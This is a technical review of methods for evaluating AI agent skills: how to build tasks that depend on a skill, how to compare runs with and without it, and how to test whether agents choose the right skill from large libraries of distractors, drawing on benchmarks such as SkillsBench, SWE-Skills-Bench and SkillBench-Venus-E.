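The table below compares the faults using versions of one task. In each version, the firm's financial year starts in February and the agent can add numbers. The last column shows what happens when someone replaces the sales figures and updates the verifier but does not change the skill.

| Version | Without the skill | With the skill | With the skill and new figures |
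|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable without the skill: last year's report in the folder shows the quarters | passes | passes | passes |
| Answer in the skill: its worked example prints the totals for this very table | fails | passes | fails if the agent copies them |
| Dependent: only the skill says when the year starts | fails | passes | passes |

A comparison with and without the skill exposes the first version, but only the new figures separate the second from the third.

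The dependent version still needs data that gives different results under the right and wrong skills. Sales of 100 a month with a July peak of 400 distinguish the firm's calendar from one starting in January, but not from one starting in April, which a skill for tax filings might use. July falls in the second quarter of both the firm's year and the April year, so both give quarterly totals of 300, 600, 300 and 300, and an agent that opened the tax skill by mistake would pass.

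Steadily rising sales remove the coincidence, so an agent has to use the right starting month to get the right total. If sales are 90 in January and grow by 10 each month, the first quarter totals 300 when the fiscal year starts in January, 330 when it starts in February, 360 for March and 390 for April.

A model could still guess February. Many American retailers start their financial year then, so a request that mentions shops might be enough of a clue. The author could choose a less common month, or give different versions of the task different start months, each with its own skill.

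### Filtering by trial runs

Once the tasks are written, the most direct way to check that they depend on the skill is to run them with and without it and discard those that show too little difference. Zhu and colleagues set three conditions, which they test with five strong agents. The pass rate without the skill must be at most 30%, the right skill must raise it by at least 40 percentage points, and successful runs with the skill must include, on average, at least 70% of its key steps. The third condition guards against tasks that agents can pass while ignoring most of the skill's instructions.

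A task whose pass rate rises from 30% without help to 70% with it barely meets the first two conditions. A task that rises from 45% to 95% does not meet both, despite its larger gain, because agents pass it too often without help.

The right skill raised the average pass rate by 13.4 points across the SkillsBench tasks, but by 50.8 points on the test tasks that Zhu and colleagues selected with their filter. Part of this gap arises because the filter requires a 40-point gain, and selecting on noisy results exaggerates it further. The gap is still good evidence that some SkillsBench tasks depend heavily on their skills while many hardly do. *Skill-Venus* applies a much looser filter, a single comparison in the skill's favour, to build a collection of nearly 100,000 tasks.

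Zhong and colleagues also use a looser filter than Zhu and colleagues, allowing up to five passes in ten without the skill, but they investigated why tasks failed it. In one SkillsBench task, citation-check, the agent must find the fake references in a bibliography. Zhong and colleagues discarded this task because agents solved it reliably without a skill. The agents only had to search the web and compare what they found with the file.

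Zhong and colleagues tried several versions of the task before making this decision. They built similar bibliographies, reworded and shortened the instructions, and added posters and blog posts that are hard to find through Google Scholar. Agents still succeeded, so they concluded that the task itself was too simple. Trying several versions is a sensible precaution, because an easy example can make a useful task look bad, and discarding that task would waste its author's work.

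Sometimes the problem is the skill rather than the task. In SkillsBench's travel-planning task, the original skills mostly explained how to run ready-made Python scripts, which a capable agent could learn by reading the code. Zhong and colleagues kept the task and wrote a new skill about planning a trip within the user's constraints.

None of these filters tests what happens when the agent opens a different skill, so the tax-calendar coincidence would pass every one of them.

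### Tests that reward the procedure

A task can also seem to depend on its skill because the verifier requires the skill's method. *Beyond Gain* excluded two SkillsBench tasks for this reason.

One was travel-planning, whose test checks the run record for calls to particular functions that the skill supplies. An agent that produces a good itinerary and meets 10 of the 11 requirements still scores zero if it doesn't call those functions.

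In the other task, mario-coin-counting, the agent must count the coins in a video of a game. The reference answer samples the video at its I-frames, the frames that a compressed video file stores whole, and the test requires exactly that number of frames. An agent that samples the video once a second fails even if it counts the coins correctly.

Pass rates alone can't reveal this fault. Agents without the skill almost always fail such tasks and agents with it can pass. Filters select for this pattern, so a strict one would tend to keep these tasks. Leaving these two tasks in would have changed the estimates in *Beyond Gain* by at most 0.02 points, but they would matter more in a small benchmark selected for large gains. Finding them requires reading the verifier and checking whether it would accept a correct result reached another way.

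The February calendar is also a convention, but it is fair to fail an agent for ignoring it because people rely on it. A manager who compares the report with last year's will draw the wrong conclusion if the quarters don't match, whereas someone who wants the coins counted has no obvious use for a particular way of sampling frames.

Some procedures matter in themselves, such as a rule against editing a live database, and a benchmark can openly test whether agents follow them. Han and colleagues score whether the agent followed the skill's procedure separately from whether it produced the requested result, so a reader can tell which of the two went wrong.

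### Are filtered tasks too unusual?

A critic could object that tasks written to depend on a skill are unlike real work, because task writers search for cases where a model fails without help, and those cases may be rare. *Beyond Gain* cites an evaluation of 49 public software-engineering skills in which 39 did not raise the pass rate. For 24 of those 39, agents passed every task with or without the skill.

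Making a task realistic can also conflict with making it depend on the skill. Li and colleagues reject made-up scenarios and purely synthetic data, and they want instructions that a knowledgeable person could carry out without the skill. Those rules keep SkillsBench close to professional work, but they would exclude ToolQA's invented diary and the fictional legal systems in CL-bench. They would also exclude the sales task, because an outsider can't work out from accounting knowledge when this firm's year begins.

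The critic is right about averages. Suppose a wrong choice lowers the score by 50 points for the 10 skills in that evaluation outside the 39, and does not change it for the 39. The average drop over all 49 skills is about 10 points, but on a benchmark built only from the 10, it would be 50.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to compare how well agents choose skills. Adding tasks for the 39 skills that showed no gain would make the benchmark more typical but less able to distinguish agents that choose well from those that choose badly.

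Public skills may not be typical either. Many record general know-how that a model could have learned in training, while a firm's own skills are more likely to contain private facts and local rules. Tasks that depend on the right skill could therefore be more common inside a firm than one would estimate from public collections. The firm can check by running a random sample of its own tasks with and without the skills.

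Benchmark authors can reduce the problem by recording what they discard. The main dataset in *Beyond Gain* came from 3,000 skills, and the researchers dropped 859 because the model did too well without them. They later wrote new tasks for 115 of the dropped skills, without filtering for difficulty, and used the results to estimate the filter's effect.

Among the skills that a published rule would retire, the share for which the model failed both with and without the skill was 17.9% before correcting for the filter and 9.9% after. Of all the skills for which the model failed both ways, the rule would retire 57.5% before the correction and 57.2% after. The filter changes how common each kind of skill is, which affects the first figure but has little effect on the second, because the second covers only one kind of skill. Similarly, filtered tasks can show how much an agent loses by choosing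 wrongly when a task depends on its skill, but only an unfiltered sample can show how often tasks depend on their skills.

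## Comparing results with and without the skill

Comparing results with and without the skill can help filter tasks. Several benchmarks also report the difference between the two results, the skill gain, as their main result.

Before agent skills existed, researchers checked benchmarks by removing part of the input. In natural-language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models on the hypothesis alone. On several datasets these models still did better than always giving the most common answer, so the hypotheses must have contained clues to some of the answers. Running agents without the skill is a way to check a skill benchmark for the same fault.

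### Changing only the skill

The comparison works as follows.

1. Fix the task, the model and its settings, the harness, the budget and the verifier.
2. Start every run in a fresh copy of the same container, an isolated software environment with the task's files in it.
3. Supply the right skill in one condition and remove it in the other. Keep the wording of the request the same.
4. Run each condition several times, with both conditions running over the same period.
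5. Subtract the no-skill pass rate from the supplied-skill pass rate for each task, then average the differences.

Li and colleagues run each condition three times. In BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the public release of the benchmark, the commands for the two conditions differ only in their skill options. One gives the path to the task's skill folder and the other turns skills off.

Fresh containers matter because files can carry information from one run to the next. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues had one agent session write skills for a task and a second session solve it with only those skills. The Claude Code runs used the same container for both sessions, so the second session could also have had access to other files from the first.

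The timing in step 4 matters because a company can update a hosted model without telling its users, which makes an old no-skill score a risky baseline for a new supplied-skill run. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) simulated a registry that lists a skill only if it passes a with-and-without test. In one simulation, the skill did nothing, but the model had improved since the stored no-skill run, enough to raise a 50% chance of passing to 62%. Every decision rule they tried then admitted the useless skill between 65% and 99% of the time.

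"The same budget" can mean the same limit or the same amount of computing used. Reading a skill uses tokens, the word fragments that models process, and following it may take extra steps. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) found that adding a full skill raised the average input from 287 to 1,293 tokens. Under a common limit, the agent with the skill may therefore do more computing than the agent without it.

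*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, distinguishes whether to install a skill, given all the resources it uses, from whether the skill is the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Answering the second question requires letting the agent without the skill use a similar amount of computing in some other way. In a study of web agents that Zhang cites, the gains from added components often vanished when the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed view of each page. A task with a tight limit can therefore seem to require a skill when an agent without it only needs a little longer.

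### Closing other routes to the same information

Deleting a skill may not be enough to keep it from the agent, because many benchmark skills come from public collections and an agent with web access could download a copy during a no-skill run. The SkillsBench task format requires task authors to declare whether a task has no network access, full access or access only to listed hosts. If a task needs one outside service, its author can allow only that service.

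Other skills can leak information too. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests skills inside real code repositories, after removing any skill folders already there. Li and colleagues treat skills that come with a harness as part of the harness, so both conditions have them. If one of those skills covers the same procedure as the task's own skill, the measured gain will be small even though the procedure matters.

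A second tool can have the same effect. In the sales example, a search tool for the firm's documents might return a memo about the February calendar. The author can remove the search tool, but must remove it from both conditions. If only the no-skill agent loses it, the comparison measures the combined effect of the skill and the search tool.

*Agent Skills Matter* (2026) uses a weaker form of removal. The skill stays installed, and the prompt tells the agent not to open it or rely on it. This works only if the agent obeys, and it adds an instruction that the other condition lacks. The agent may still see the skill's name and description, which, as Zhang points out, can change its behaviour even if it never opens the skill. A description such as "reports for our financial year, which starts on 1 February" would reveal the whole answer.

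### Taking the difference for each task

Suppose an agent attempts three office tasks three times in each condition.

| Task | No skill | Right skill supplied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales with a July peak | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +100 points |
| Quarterly sales, flat all year | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 points |
| Matching invoices to payments | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −33 points |

The average pass rate rises 22 points with the skill, from 56% to 78%, but no single task has a gain close to that. Only the first task gives good evidence that the skill matters. The third task's lower result might be due to chance. Comparing each task's results with and without the skill also keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring a small gain.

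Real results are just as uneven. Chettupalli and Dingari reanalysed the released SkillsBench results, which give the number of passes in three runs for each combination of task, model and harness. In 54% of these combinations, the agent passed the same number of runs with the skill as without it.

Measuring a skill's effect requires runs without the skill. Comparing attempts in which the agent opened the skill with attempts in which it did not can mislead, because the two groups of tasks can differ in difficulty. Zhang describes a study of 17 models in which a model could do worse on tasks where it retrieved a skill than it had done on them with skills disabled, even though it did better on those tasks than on the rest.

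A fair comparison counts every attempt in which the skill was supplied, including those where the agent ignored it. Counting only the attempts in which the agent opened the skill can make a useless skill look helpful, even when there are no-skill runs to compare against. In an extreme example from Zhang, the agent passes half its attempts with or without the skill, but opens the skill only in attempts that are going to succeed. Those attempts pass 100% of the time, while separate no-skill attempts at the same tasks pass 50% of the time, so the useless skill appears to add 50 percentage points.

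### SkillsBench and normalised gain

Li and colleagues ran their 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Supplying the skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. The table shows a few of the combinations.

| Harness and model | No skill | Skills supplied | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
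| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 points | 38.1% |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 points | 31.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 points | 37.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 points | 12.1% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 points | 4.9% |

The last column allows for the fact that an agent with a high no-skill pass rate has less room to improve. Normalised gain, which Li and colleagues took from research on physics teaching, is the share of that room the skill fills:

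normalised gain = (pass rate with skill − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

Codex with GPT-5.5 fails 53.2% of attempts without skills and gains 19.7 points with them, so its normalised gain is 19.7 / 53.2, or 37.0%. Kimi K2.6 gains slightly more points but fails more often without skills, so its normalised gain is lower.

Normalised gain becomes unstable near the top of the scale. An agent that goes from 95% to 97% has a normalised gain of 40%, although the 2-point increase could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues therefore report the plain gain as well. The plain gain is more useful for skill discriminability because it is closer to the number of points an agent can lose by making a wrong choice.

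Much of the average gain comes from a few tasks. The ten with the largest gains improved by an average of 67 points, which accounts for 7.7 of the 16.6 points overall. The other 77 tasks averaged gains of about 10 points. On one task about replaying a language model's cache, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Ten tasks with such large gains could be more useful for testing selection than most of the rest.

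Gains also varied by subject, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned less of the specialised procedure for natural science during training. Compact skills added 19.0 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7, so a badly written skill can make a promising task useless for telling agents apart.

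On 13 tasks the pass rate was lower with the skills. If a drop is real, agents score higher on that task by ignoring the right skill. But the largest drop was 7.4 points, which is only four passes, since each task had 54 attempts per condition. A difference that small could well be due to chance.

Counting the tasks with a lower pass rate when the agent has the skill tends to exaggerate the harm. Zhang gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of passing each task, with or without the skill, and makes three attempts in each condition. About 34% of tasks will show a lower pass rate with the skill by chance, though the skill harms none of them.

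Li and colleagues found better evidence of harm by reading the run records. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method that the agent would otherwise have used. Others led the agent to use a solver it could not debug.

These figures are for models that companies have since replaced, and a stronger model may need some of the skills less. BenchFlow's public results board covered 24 combinations by June 2026. Its scores leave out runs that hit the time limit, but the paper counts such a run as a failure if no completed run could replace it. The two sets of figures therefore aren't exactly comparable.

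### Almost no gain in SWE-Skills-Bench

Han, Zhang and colleagues tested 98 public skills for software engineering and got a very different result. A language model read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks to exercise it in a real code repository. A model then turned the tasks' requirements into automatic tests. Each task ran once with the skill and once without it under each of four combinations of model and harness, giving 3,920 pairs of runs.

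On average, agents passed 76.6% of the tests without the skill and 76.9% with it. The researchers classed 92 of the 98 skills as having no statistically significant effect, four as helpful and two as harmful. Ten tasks per skill is a small sample, so the 92 may include skills with modest effects.

*Beyond Gain* cites the first version of the paper, which covered 49 skills and reported an average gain of 1.2%. The latest version covers twice as many skills, and its average gain is even closer to zero.

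The two runs gave identical results in 69% of pairs. Agents still had room to improve, since both runs failed at least one test in about half of those pairs. A more likely explanation for the identical results is that the requests left the skills little to add. Each request names the files that may need changing and lists the conditions the finished work must meet. This may already include what a SkillsBench agent would have to learn from its skill.

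The few large effects are more informative than the average. One skill teaches agents to use Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill, and the share of tests passed rose from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents without the skill often wrote their own settings code, which passed the tests they wrote but failed the benchmark's tests.

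A skill of templates for GitHub's automated workflows lowered the agent's score on one task from 100% to 12.5%. The request told the agent to put its files in a folder named "ci". The skill contained a very similar template for a different folder, and the agent followed the template, so most of the tests couldn't find the files.

### SkillBench-Venus-E and leave-one-out removal

*Skill-Venus* includes a benchmark, SkillBench-Venus-E, of 250 tasks selected for their skill gain. Of these, 226 use one skill and 24 use several.

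For single-skill tasks, the researchers compared three models' scores with and without the skill. A score is the share of the task's criteria that the model met. A model qualified on a task if it scored at least 0.8 with the skill and at least 0.2 more than without it. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would qualify, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 would not, because a score below 0.8 might mean the task is too hard even with the skill. The researchers drew tasks from three groups, in which one, two or all three models had qualified, so some tasks entered the benchmark on the basis of a single model's improvement.

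Tasks with several skills need another check, because a gain from the whole set does not show that each skill contributed. The researchers used leave-one-out removal, in which the agent runs the task with all the skills, with none, and with each skill removed in turn. They kept a task only if at least one agent scored higher with the full set than in every other condition.

Suppose a quarterly report needs the calendar skill and a second skill with the firm's rules for refunds.

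| Skills supplied | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Calendar and refunds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Calendar only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Refunds only | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Task A passes the check, but Task B fails it. The agent does just as well on Task B without the refunds skill, perhaps because the sales data contain no refunds. Both tasks would have shown a gain of 0.7 if the full set had been compared with no skills. On Task A, an agent that finds one skill and misses the other loses points, so the benchmark can detect a partly correct choice.

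Leave-one-out removal can miss skills that overlap. If two skills both state the February calendar, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but a firm that deleted both would make the agent fail. The rule is still right to reject such a task for a selection test, because an agent could open either skill and pass. The rule also sets no minimum difference between the scores, so a task could qualify because of a small chance difference.

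The researchers then tested 11 models, with three runs per task in each condition. The share of runs that met every criterion rose from 13.9% without skills to 59.0% with them. Choosing tasks for their large gains explains little of this increase, though it can inflate the results of the models used to choose them. GLM-5.3-Flash, which was used to build the tasks, gained 49.2 points, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-Flash, which were not, gained 49.3 and 57.1.

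Only the agents with skills got a short reminder to inspect and use the relevant ones, so the comparison changed more than the skills. The gain comes from the skills and the reminder together. Agents in ordinary use get no such reminder and might open fewer skills.

### Why the gains differ so much

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench | SkillBench-Venus-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 87 | 980 | 250 |
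| What the score measures | Attempts passed | Tests passed | Attempts meeting every criterion |
| No skill | 33.9% | 76.6% | 13.9% |
| Right skill supplied | 50.5% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Gain | 16.6 points | 0.3 points | 45.1 points |
| How the agent gets the skill | Finds it in the task's skill folder | A command loads it | Finds it after a reminder |

The gain on SkillBench-Venus-E is almost three times the gain on SkillsBench. Both papers also report a figure called g, but they define it differently, so comparing the published figures directly would greatly overstate the difference between the benchmarks. Li and colleagues use normalised gain, which averages 25.5% on SkillsBench. *Skill-Venus* divides the gain by the no-skill score, which gives 325%. The Venus figure is about 52% as a normalised gain, and the SkillsBench figure is about 49% as a percentage of the no-skill score.

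The difference in points shows that a missing skill lowers the pass rate more on the Venus tasks, at least for the models tested. If agents that choose the wrong skill pass about as often as agents with no skill, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would score about 7 points higher on SkillsBench than one that chooses correctly 50% of the time, and about 18 points higher on SkillBench-Venus-E. It would therefore take far fewer runs to tell the two agents apart on SkillBench-Venus-E.

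The Venus researchers filtered their tasks for skill gain much more strictly than SkillsBench's reviewers did, and the benchmarks used different models and harnesses. So the results do not show that the Venus skills are better written, or that skills usually raise pass rates by 45 points.

### Separating the skill's content from its length

Removing a skill removes its information, but it also removes a page or more of text. Extra text might make an agent work more carefully, or it might distract the agent. A comparison with a no-skill run can't separate these effects from the effect of the skill's information.

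Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench lacks this control and call for comparisons with random or irrelevant text of the same length. As indirect evidence, they report that when agents wrote their own skills, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points below the no-skill rate, so text in the form of a skill does not automatically help. But agents sometimes never found the skills they had written, so in those cases the text had little chance to help or harm. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares the original SkillsBench skills with four rewritten versions, but it does not rule out an effect of length either.

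At least three studies have used an irrelevant or uninformative skill, often called a placebo. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 18 questions about details from particular research papers, such as reagent doses. It also introduced 260 small tasks governed by arbitrary rules, such as an invented way of calculating a checksum. The models answered in one attempt and did not act as agents. Huang also had models answer in one attempt, on 56 data-science tasks. The placebo was a guide to setting up office supplies that had similar headings to the real skill and was within 1% of its length.

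| Test | No skill | Irrelevant skill | Relevant skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, facts from research papers | 0% | 0% | 61% to 78% |
| Sha and colleagues, invented rules | 0% | 0% | 72% to 100% |
| Huang, data-science tasks | 68.3% | 66.9% | 67.5% |

In the first two rows, the extra text had no effect by itself, and the skill's content accounted for the entire difference. This is expected, because unrelated text cannot reveal an invented rule. In the third row, the relevant skill did no better than advice about office supplies. A language model wrote Huang's skills, which covered general methods that the tested models could probably already apply. Huang did not include an expert-written skill, so the study cannot show whether a better one would have helped on those tasks.

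Irrelevant text can also lower scores. Sha and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of ordinary programming and data tasks with no skill and 84% with the placebo. Comparing the right skill with the placebo then gives a larger gain than comparing it with no skill. The placebo comparison better measures what the content contributes, while the no-skill comparison better indicates whether installing the skill will help.

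Chettupalli and Dingari tried placebos on tasks with house rules much like the February calendar. In one set, the correct answer depended on a rule that a certain code in a list of orders marked internal tests. With two models, their procedure admitted the skills that explained the rules and rejected placebos of similar length. In a later study using other authors' skills, however, a placebo on the same topic raised the pass rate by itself, and the procedure admitted it. A general text about a topic may lead a model to use information it already learned in training. An unrelated placebo is therefore better for measuring the effect of length, while one on the same topic tests whether the skill's specific instructions matter.

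Placebos are harder to use with agents, because an agent working on a sales report has no reason to open a guide to office supplies. If it doesn't open the guide, only the guide's short description is added to its context. One solution is to keep the real skill's name and description but replace its instructions with irrelevant text of the same length. The agent then has the same reason to open the file, and the two conditions differ only in the file's contents.

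Few benchmarks do this, so some of the reported gains may come from the extra text. That share is probably small on tasks that agents almost never pass without the skill. The concern is more serious when the gain is a few points on tasks that agents already pass fairly often.

### A useful skill may still be hard to choose

Even a large skill gain does not show that an agent can pick the right skill out of a library, because these experiments give the agent little or no choice. SWE-Skills-Bench loads the correct skill with a command. Agents in SkillsBench and SkillBench-Venus-E have to open the skill themselves, but they receive only the skills that go with the task, so an agent that opened all of them would do well.

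Removing a skill also doesn't show what happens when the agent follows a distractor. Chettupalli and Dingari come closer to testing this by using skills that state false rules. On the order-list tasks, whenever the results with and without the false skill differed, the attempt with the false skill failed. But on a set of mathematics tasks, a skill they had written to do harm slightly helped one of the models. A benchmark author can do a similar check by running each task a third time with the most likely distractor in place of the right skill. If the agent still passes, the task can't detect that mistake, even if its skill gain is large.

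Sha and colleagues show that a skill can be valuable and still not be selected. On their 18 research questions, the four models scored 69% on average when the researchers supplied the right skill, but all four scored zero when a keyword search of skill titles chose the skills. The right skills were in the library, but the search returned unrelated ones, such as a recipe for the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

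## Making the agent choose among many skills

A benchmark author can turn a test of a skill's content into a test of selection by putting the skill in a library with others and leaving the agent to find it. The task, the request and the verifier stay the same. The gain from giving the agent the right skill directly is a rough upper limit on the gain from giving it the library, and the difference between the two is what the agent loses by having to choose.

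### The design of SkillBuffBench

Dong and colleagues built SkillBuffBench around the no-skill, supplied-skill and library conditions. Researchers in materials science and biology contributed its four tasks and the skills they use for those tasks. In one task, the agent gets an X-ray diffraction pattern and must identify the crystal that produced it.

The plan is to run 11 models in each of four harnesses, because harnesses present skills differently. Each combination attempts every task three times per condition, with memory off and again with it on, for a total of 3,168 runs. Some harnesses keep notes between sessions, and an agent that remembers which skill worked last time no longer has to choose, so the main results will come from runs with memory off. Every harness gets the same tools for a given task. Otherwise, a harness with many built-in tools might seem to gain little from skills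 only because it needed them less.

There are no scores yet, and four tasks will be a small sample from which to judge how well agents choose in general.

### From supplied skills to a search of 34,000

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports a similar comparison on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task in each setting. The table shows the pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Setting | Pass rate | Gain over no skill |
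|---|---|---|
| Right skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| Right skills, which the agent may open or ignore | 51.2% | 15.8 points |
| Right skills mixed with distractors, five skills in all | 43.5% | 8.1 points |
| Search of 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% | 4.7 points |
| Search of 34,000 skills, without the right ones | 38.4% | 3.0 points |
| No skills | 35.4% | |

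If we treat the second row as the supplied condition and the third as the library, supplying the skills adds 15.8 points, and mixing in distractors removes 7.7 of them, or about half. When the agent has to search the large collection, it loses 11.1 of the 15.8 points, or 70%.

Some of that larger loss comes from the search. The best search method returned only 65.5% of the right skills in its top five results, and an agent can't choose a skill it never sees. A benchmark that includes a search therefore needs to record the search results to distinguish a failed search from a bad choice.

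The first two rows show that "supplied" can mean either that the agent is forced to load the skills or that it can ignore them. With no distractors present, being able to ignore the skills lowered Claude's pass rate by 4.2 points and Qwen3.5's by 9.6, from 41.2% to 31.6%. Adding distractors then raised Qwen's pass rate slightly, to 33.7%. Having to choose among distractors therefore appears not to hurt Qwen if the baseline is 31.6%, but to lower its pass rate by 7.5 points if the baseline is 41.2%. A benchmark meant to measure the full effect of leaving the choice to the agent should include a setting with forced loading.

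Without the right skills in the collection, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 2.0 and 0.8 points below their no-skill pass rates. The researchers conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but differences this small could be due to chance.

They also object that SkillsBench's skills come close to a step-by-step solution. For a task about finding flood days at river stations, three skills together give the data source, the calls for downloading the data and code for counting the days. More general skills would probably improve an agent's results less, so choosing the wrong ones would make less difference.

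### What the 202-skill library cost

Song and Wei (2026) report in *More Skills, Worse Agents?* that performance fell by up to 21% when they expanded a small set of helpful skills to a library of 202. The 21% is a difference between two pass rates, so it means percentage points. Their detailed results imply that the pass rate fell from about 47% to 27%, a relative loss of more than 40%.

They included only task–model pairs in which each of the task's own skills raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. This left 38 pairs across Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang therefore calls the result a conditional case study and warns against taking it as the typical effect of a larger library. The filter is sensible for a selection test, since an agent can lose a skill's benefit only if the skill helps.

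Song and Wei sorted the runs by what the agent opened. The distractors were the skills that SkillsBench supplies for its other tasks.

| Skills the agent opened | Share of runs, right skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, right skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only right ones | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| At least one distractor | 0% | 8.9% | | 9% |
| None | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |

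These figures allow a rough split of the loss. If agents with the 202-skill library had opened the right skills as often as agents with the small set, but still passed at the rates in the last column, their overall pass rate would have been 0.88 × 45% + 0.12 × 7%, or about 40%. The actual rate was 27%, so changed choices account for about 13 points. The other 7 points, from 47% to 40%, were lost because agents passed less often even after making the same kind of choice. Song and Wei estimate a loss of 14 points from selection and 7 from the longer list of skills, but only the first estimate is clearly above zero.

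The two models failed in different ways. With the full library, Haiku opened no skill in 66% of runs, up from 19%. Sonnet rarely failed to open a skill, but it opened a distractor in 14% of runs. For Sonnet alone, selection accounts for only an estimated 4 of the 15 lost points, and neither those 4 points nor the other 11 are distinguishable from zero. The conclusion that selection is the main problem therefore rests mostly on Haiku's results.

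Sorting runs this way also mixes the effect of skill choice with that of task difficulty. With the full library, Sonnet passed 80% of the runs in which it used no skill, compared with 51% of those in which it used only the right ones. It probably skipped skills on tasks it could already do.

### Agents that open nothing

Haiku's behaviour is common. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) added up to 1,000 randomly chosen skills to 82 SkillsBench tasks and tested three models. On average, the agents opened 73.6% of the right skills when none were added and 27.4% when 1,000 were. With 1,000 added, they opened no skill at all in more than half of runs. Han and colleagues found the same kind of failure in much smaller libraries. The main drop came between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30. In most of the failures in the larger libraries, the agent opened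 no skill.

In the three-condition comparison, GLM-5 scores 26.8% with no skill, 57.3% with the right skills and 42.7% with 1,000 distractors added. Having to choose removed 14.6 points of the 30.5-point gain. These figures are Pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in three attempts, so they aren't comparable with the single-attempt pass rates above.

Pass@3 can also hide a selection problem. With 100 distractors, the share of correct skills that GLM-5 opened fell by 24.6 points, but its Pass@3 fell by only 1.2 points. Pass@3 gives full credit for one success in three attempts, and a strong agent can sometimes solve the task without the skill. A single-attempt pass rate is more sensitive to occasional bad choices.

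The agents could usually recognise the right skills when selection was their only task. When GLM-5 was only asked to pick skills from a list of the right ones and 1,000 distractors, it found 82.5% of the right ones. While working on the task, it opened 20.9% of them. A benchmark that tests selection as a separate multiple-choice question would therefore greatly overestimate how well this agent chooses skills during real work.

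Readable descriptions of irrelevant skills seem to draw agents away from the relevant ones. On ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the distractors with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Agents then opened 63.9% of the right skills, up from 18.6%. Masking the descriptions alone had almost the same effect. Since the list stayed about as long, its length was not the main reason agents had missed the right skills.

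The number of skills is a poor measure of how hard it is to choose from a library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which selection accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills but only 64% with 256. GLM-5 did better than 64% with 1,000 distractors when it only had to choose a skill. The survey attributes such differences partly to the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap.

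A library can also grow after an agent has begun to use it. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist agents in stages, while earlier ones remain as possible distractors. Some agents then fail tasks they used to solve, even though the model has not changed. A firm that tests its agent only once, with its current library, would miss these failures.

### Choosing the distractors

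The choice of distractors determines which mistakes a benchmark can detect. Suppose the right skill is the February calendar skill for sales reports.

| Kind of distractor | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Editing a video | The agent stops looking for a relevant skill |
| Similar in wording | Quarterly tax filings | The agent matches words and overlooks the purpose |
| Similar in function but wrong | Sales reports for a subsidiary whose year starts in October | The agent overlooks a condition in the description |

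Random distractors are easy to add and make a library realistically long, but agents rarely confuse them with the right skill. In Liu and colleagues' study, agents opened a wrong skill in only 2.3% of cases. Random distractors therefore mainly test whether the agent opens any skill.

Distractors that resemble the right skill test an agent's choice more directly than random ones do. *In the Wild* used the agent's own search to find similar distractors, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 points when shown only five skills. With 1,000 random distractors, the same model's Pass@3 fell by 2.7 points on a different selection of SkillsBench tasks. The comparison is only suggestive because Pass@3 is more lenient, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

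Zhu and colleagues give each task two unrelated skills and three that resemble the right one but don't apply. This mix is a good default because an agent can fail either by ignoring the library or by choosing carelessly from it.

A distractor of the third kind must have a description that lets a careful reader reject it, and following the skill must change the result. The subsidiary's skill meets the first condition if its description names the subsidiary. Otherwise, an agent that opens the skill has made a reasonable guess. The skill meets the second condition only if the sales figures give different totals for a year that starts in October.

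### Canary tools

A call to an ordinary distractor shows that the agent chose wrongly, but not why. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) uses canary tools to help identify the reason. Each canary is a copy of a real tool with one property changed, so calling it suggests which property the agent overlooked. Anand and Chattaraj made six canaries from each of 12 tools for weather, mathematics, files, searches and databases.

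| Kind of canary | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | Its description mentions old, stored results | `find_online`, for the latest exchange rate |
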